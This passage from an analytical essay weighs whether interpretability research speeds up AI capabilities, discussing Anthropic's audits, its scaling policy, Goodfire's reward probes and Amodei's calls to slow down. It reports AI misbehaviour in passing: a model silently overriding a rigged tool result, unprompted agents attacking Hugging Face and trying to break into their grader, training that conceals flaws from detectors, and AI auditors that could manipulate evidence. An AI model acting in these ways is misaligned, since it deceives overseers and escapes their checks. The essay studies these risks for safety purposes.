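If training with the tool fixes half of the flaws and the developer would act on 90% of what an audit found, it should keep the tool for audits. If it would act on only 10%, training with the tool is much better, even though this ruins the tool for audits. Footnote 8 therefore makes most sense for a developer that is willing to delay a release over audit results.

The tool used in training can't measure k, because cured and concealed flaws produce the same reading on it. The developer needs a second check that wasn't used in training. Someone can check a false claim by looking up, for example, how often Babe Ruth won the World Series, but no such reference exists for hidden goals. A developer who guesses k wrongly there may release a dangerous model with more confidence than before. Goodfire sensibly started with false claims, but success with them is little evidence that the method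 would work in the cases Amodei had in mind.

### What Anthropic does with Claude

Anthropic says it never trained Mythos Preview on feature readings. This follows the footnote's stronger recommendation, but the statement covers only one model and doesn't commit the company to doing the same in future.

Much of Anthropic's alignment training instead works on data and training environments. For instance, Anthropic reports that nearly all the environments meant to make Claude 4 harmless were chats without tools. Researchers later added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need for the request, which substantially reduced misconduct in tests where the model acted as an agent. They also found that training directly on the kind of scenario used in a test can suppress bad behaviour there without making the model behave well elsewhere. This is evidence from Anthropic's own training that the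 argument in footnote 8 also applies to behavioural tests.

Anthropic's practice fits less well with the footnote's second recommendation. During the training of Mythos Preview, researchers sometimes fixed problems that features had helped them find. Anthropic had monitored earlier models in this way on a smaller scale. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the company tracked features related to evaluations through the later stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training and found that they became more active. Such monitoring leaks information only if developers change the training because of what they saw and then rely on the same features in the release audit.

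Amodei didn't say how many such rounds are too many, and Anthropic hasn't said how many it has done. A few dozen repairs to broken environments probably leak little information into training. When researchers fix a bug that left a model without a tool for deleting files, they remove a cause of bad behaviour that has nothing to do with how the features work. Repeatedly adjusting the training until the deception features stopped activating would be different. Anthropic's practice would be much easier to judge if it listed the changes it made in response to features and named the tools it kept out of training entirely.

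For now, the amount of compute NLAs need helps protect their independence. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every set of activations it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, and it remains mostly a tool for audits. But the company is working to make NLAs more efficient, and once they are efficient enough to run throughout training, their independence will depend on Anthropic deciding not to use them that way.

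### When is a repair also a capability gain?

Most of the faults described in this section made a model less useful as well as less safe. A customer who asks a question in English wants an answer in English. A programmer whose model cheats on its tests gets code that doesn't work, and a model that invents court cases is no use to a lawyer.

Another example from the Opus 4.6 audit shows how closely safety and capabilities are connected. Researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had secretly rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with an attribution graph. A developer might use this finding to make the model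 report tool results honestly, but it would also help a developer who only wanted a better agent, since agents depend on tools for almost everything they do.

Companies already have strong commercial reasons to fix visible faults, so using interpretability to fix one advances capabilities only by the time it saves. If it traced the language problem a week sooner, it sped up one team's capabilities work by less than a week. A method that made a whole class of training practical would advance capabilities far more.

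Goodfire's reward probes might be such a method. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to score the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000. Scoring them with probes cost about $3,800, or one-ninetieth as much. The probe figure appears to leave out the cost of having Gemini label the examples for the probes. Few developers would have paid for Gemini scoring, so the probes made possible a kind of training that would otherwise have been too expensive to attempt, rather than saving Goodfire $340,000.

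The probes also improved the original model's results without any training. When the researchers generated 256 possible corrections for each false claim and used the probes to choose among them, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations distinguished good corrections from bad ones better than its written ratings did. This measured gain in ability came directly from interpretability.

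The gain was limited to factual reliability, however, and the model did not become more capable in general. On standard tests, it performed about as well as the original. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 26.3 to 27.3. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

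Reinforcement learning has worked best in maths and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. If activations can supply a reward for tasks that are harder to check, developers could use reinforcement learning for many more kinds of work. Prasad and colleagues want to use activation-based rewards to reduce sycophancy, which would mainly improve safety. They also want to use them to shorten a model's code and reasoning without loss of performance, which would make the model cheaper to run.

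McGrath's claims for the larger programme are bolder. He hopes that models will learn from detailed written feedback, which contains far more information than a single score, and so need many fewer examples. In a footnote, he says he expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from the computing power that developers spend on training. He says Goodfire isn't trying to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement and wants to provide alignment methods that can keep pace in a world where others are racing. But a method that lets models learn more from each example would also help those other developers, and Goodfire expects to publish a substantial amount of its interpretability work. Goodfire has not yet demonstrated an improvement of this size.

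Anthropic does not appear to have published any measured gain in general ability or training efficiency that it credits to interpretability. Its accounts of persona vectors, NLAs and feature monitoring describe better diagnosis and, in some cases, better behaviour. One would expect this published record whether the research had done little or a good deal for capabilities, because Anthropic generally doesn't publish work that makes its models stronger.

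## How the premises of the case changed in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic said it kept its capabilities research private and had also held back the first version of Claude. The company said it began deploying the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

A company that waits like this can benefit from interpretability without moving the public frontier. Suppose a finding lets it build a model two months sooner. If it holds the model back until rivals have nearly caught up, the public gets a model that strong no sooner than it would have anyway. But if the company leads the field and releases each model when it is ready, the same finding brings the frontier forward by up to two months and gives rivals a stronger product to match.

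### Restraint at the front of the field

By 2026, Anthropic's models were among the strongest available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that a company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, and that this works best if the company leads. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". That concession applies to Anthropic, but it concerns competition between companies, not what they learn from interpretability research.

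In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He thinks this is a bad deal because even the best practices are woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote but thinks the example then has less force. Interpretability depends on leadership less than most safety practices do, because any developer can adopt a published tool, no matter who published it.

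Anthropic had also publicly committed, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

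Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

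The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it roughly defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

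The change affects a in the audit formula, the chance that the developer acts effectively on a finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would act on 80% of alarming findings when a commitment to delay applies and on 20% when none does, and that a commitment applies a quarter of the time. Then

a = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

Under a pledge that always applied, a would be 0.8, so the same interpretability tools would remove more than twice as much risk.

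That comparison assumes Anthropic would have kept the old pledge when it became hard to keep. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is on balance better than making commitments a company won't follow in practice. If Anthropic would have broken the pledge, *a* was already low and the new wording mostly makes that visible. GovAI's analysts also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

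Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluding that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises only to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether it has. The policy does add some outside pressure by requiring Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports that explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. An external reviewer must comment if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. These reports could record an interpretability finding that Anthropic chose to override. But they weigh the risks and benefits of models, and the policy does not require a similar comparison for a line of research.

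### The race with model intelligence

In the 2025 essay, Amodei wanted interpretability to mature before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", though he stressed that AI might still advance more slowly than he imagined. In September, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Anthropic (2026) states in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

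That is about when Anthropic had hoped interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems". The roadmap began with a more modest goal for interpretability. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the February version said that by 1 October 2026 Anthropic would aim to use interpretability in its alignment assessments to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of this goal, but high confidence in the other parts.

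It also warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. If a scan meant as a pre-release check takes six weeks and the company releases the model after four, the results can help explain later problems but can't inform the decision to release it.

On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. Anthropic had aimed for that evidence to reveal things that behavioural methods missed, but it did not report whether this had happened. It could reasonably have argued that it had, because suppressing signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview gave researchers information that behavioural tests probably could not. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately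 misaligned models less extensively than it intended.

None of the five goals left on the roadmap is about interpretability. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which goals are most effective for alignment and will publish more about its thinking. It still expects to run systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate research. Version 3.0 of the scaling policy says assessments at that stage will meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability. But the roadmap no longer gives a deadline for this, or a way to judge whether interpretability has made the audits better.

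Anthropic could judge this goal much as it judged another on the same roadmap. The company had promised an automated method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. For interpretability, Anthropic could plant a range of flaws in models and count how many more flaws auditors find with the tools than without them.

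Anthropic has done this on a small scale, with a planted objective. Its automated auditors missed the objective in most attempts, even with a natural language autoencoder. To detect most problems reliably, they would need success rates several times higher, across many kinds of flaw. The wider field also had trouble with reliability. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in 2024 and 2025, different teams mapping the features of the same model got different results, and features with seemingly clear labels turned out to be much vaguer.

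Anthropic has almost certainly missed its target if "by 2027" meant before the year began, but has a year left if it meant some time during 2027. In December, its interpretability team adopted an 18-month horizon, which runs to the middle of 2028. That horizon is sensible for research, but it ends more than a year after the date when Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate top research teams.

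### If time can be bought

In April 2025, Amodei called AI progress "inexorable" and thought that even companies in democratic countries would find it extremely hard to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he asks them to slow down: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, which he says is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The other was an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

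He has kept part of the 2025 premise. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he thinks developers can slow it down. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek wider international coordination. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators and had begun working with them by November.

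Amodei thinks delay is worth more now than it was in 2023 because researchers can learn much more about dangerous AI from current models. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

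If Amodei's new reasoning is right, the time lost to capability spillover matters, even when the spillover speeds up AI only slightly. The 2025 plan to use a lead to work on interpretability already implied that this time was valuable, but a defender of that essay could still have argued that a small push hardly matters when nobody can control the speed.

His reasoning also helps defend older research. Suppose models first became worth studying in 2025 and will become dangerous in 2029. If a paper published in 2022 made both dates a month earlier, researchers would still have four years with informative models. A finding in 2026 can't change the first date, so if it makes the second a month earlier, researchers lose a month of the most useful time. On this view, the induction-head paper did less harm than an equally influential paper would do now, though governments and other institutions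 might still have had a month less to prepare because of it.

Legislation could again change how much spillover matters. One of the principles Amodei proposed in November is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If a law limited how much more capable models could become each year, and developers were already at the limit, a finding that made models stronger would not speed up development. If the law limited computing power instead, a finding that halved the computation needed for training would let developers train twice as much within the limit. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or an explanation of why it decided against one.

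Some of Anthropic's rivals support slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the proposal and said his company would also take on embedded evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding models from the public would limit misuse but do much less to limit spillover, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

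### When AI systems do the research

The earlier debate about spillover mostly concerned people reading papers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI models were already writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, according to ratings by its own models. Those ratings may be generous, but METR's outside estimate also points to a substantial speedup.

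This weakens one of the main reasons Olah's bet looked safe in 2019, which was that interpretability needed too much skilled labour to compete with trial and error. An AI agent could examine a half-trained model, find that the model lacks some intermediate step, write training data to teach that step and test the result on a small model. Many copies of the agent could do this at once.

Automated researchers can also try changes at random, but every trial uses computing power, and cheap labour makes it more attractive to learn as much as possible from each one. As an invented example, suppose trial and error needs 20 training runs at $1,000 each, while careful diagnosis needs only 5 runs but also 400 hours of analysis. If analysts are paid $100 an hour, diagnosis costs $45,000 and trial and error costs $20,000. If agents do the analysis for $5 an hour, diagnosis costs only $7,000. Lower labour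 costs can therefore make diagnosis the cheaper way to improve models, even if the tools have not improved.

The same agents can speed up safety research. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks took 24 to 48 hours to produce results that had taken weeks to months in the bug bounties. Similar agents could label features, examine thousands of suspicious transcripts, or practise finding flaws that researchers had planted in other models. If they improved audits as much as the search for jailbreaks, r in the break-even test could grow very quickly.

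However, jailbreaks are unusually easy to check, because the classifier either blocks a dangerous answer or lets it through. Automated researchers can work fastest when they get a clear score for each attempt, and capabilities research has many such scores. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to test. Anthropic also tried an automated review of a sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. But the review was designed to look for egregious problems that Claude could detect, so it may have missed subtler ones.

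AI systems may also be unreliable judges of other AI systems. In its scaling policy, Anthropic warns that by the time AI can automate research, it may produce much of the evidence behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate that evidence. In an interpretability audit, a model could mislabel a feature or leave an incriminating one out of its summary. Automation would make the audit faster, but Anthropic would have less reason to trust it. Interpretability could reveal whether the automated researchers are deceptive, provided that people or independently developed tools check at least some of the work.

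Automation also makes reviewing research before publication a less important safeguard. The review that Olah described in 2023 governs what Anthropic releases to outsiders, but AI agents inside the company could use an unpublished finding the same day. The agents' work may be easier to trace, though, than an idea a person picked up from a paper. Anthropic plans to have centralised records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and wants to search them for security threats and misconduct by people or AI systems. The company or its embedded evaluators could use the same records to count how often interpretability findings led to a stronger model and estimate how much time they saved. Neither the roadmap goal nor Amodei's description of the evaluators' role includes this.
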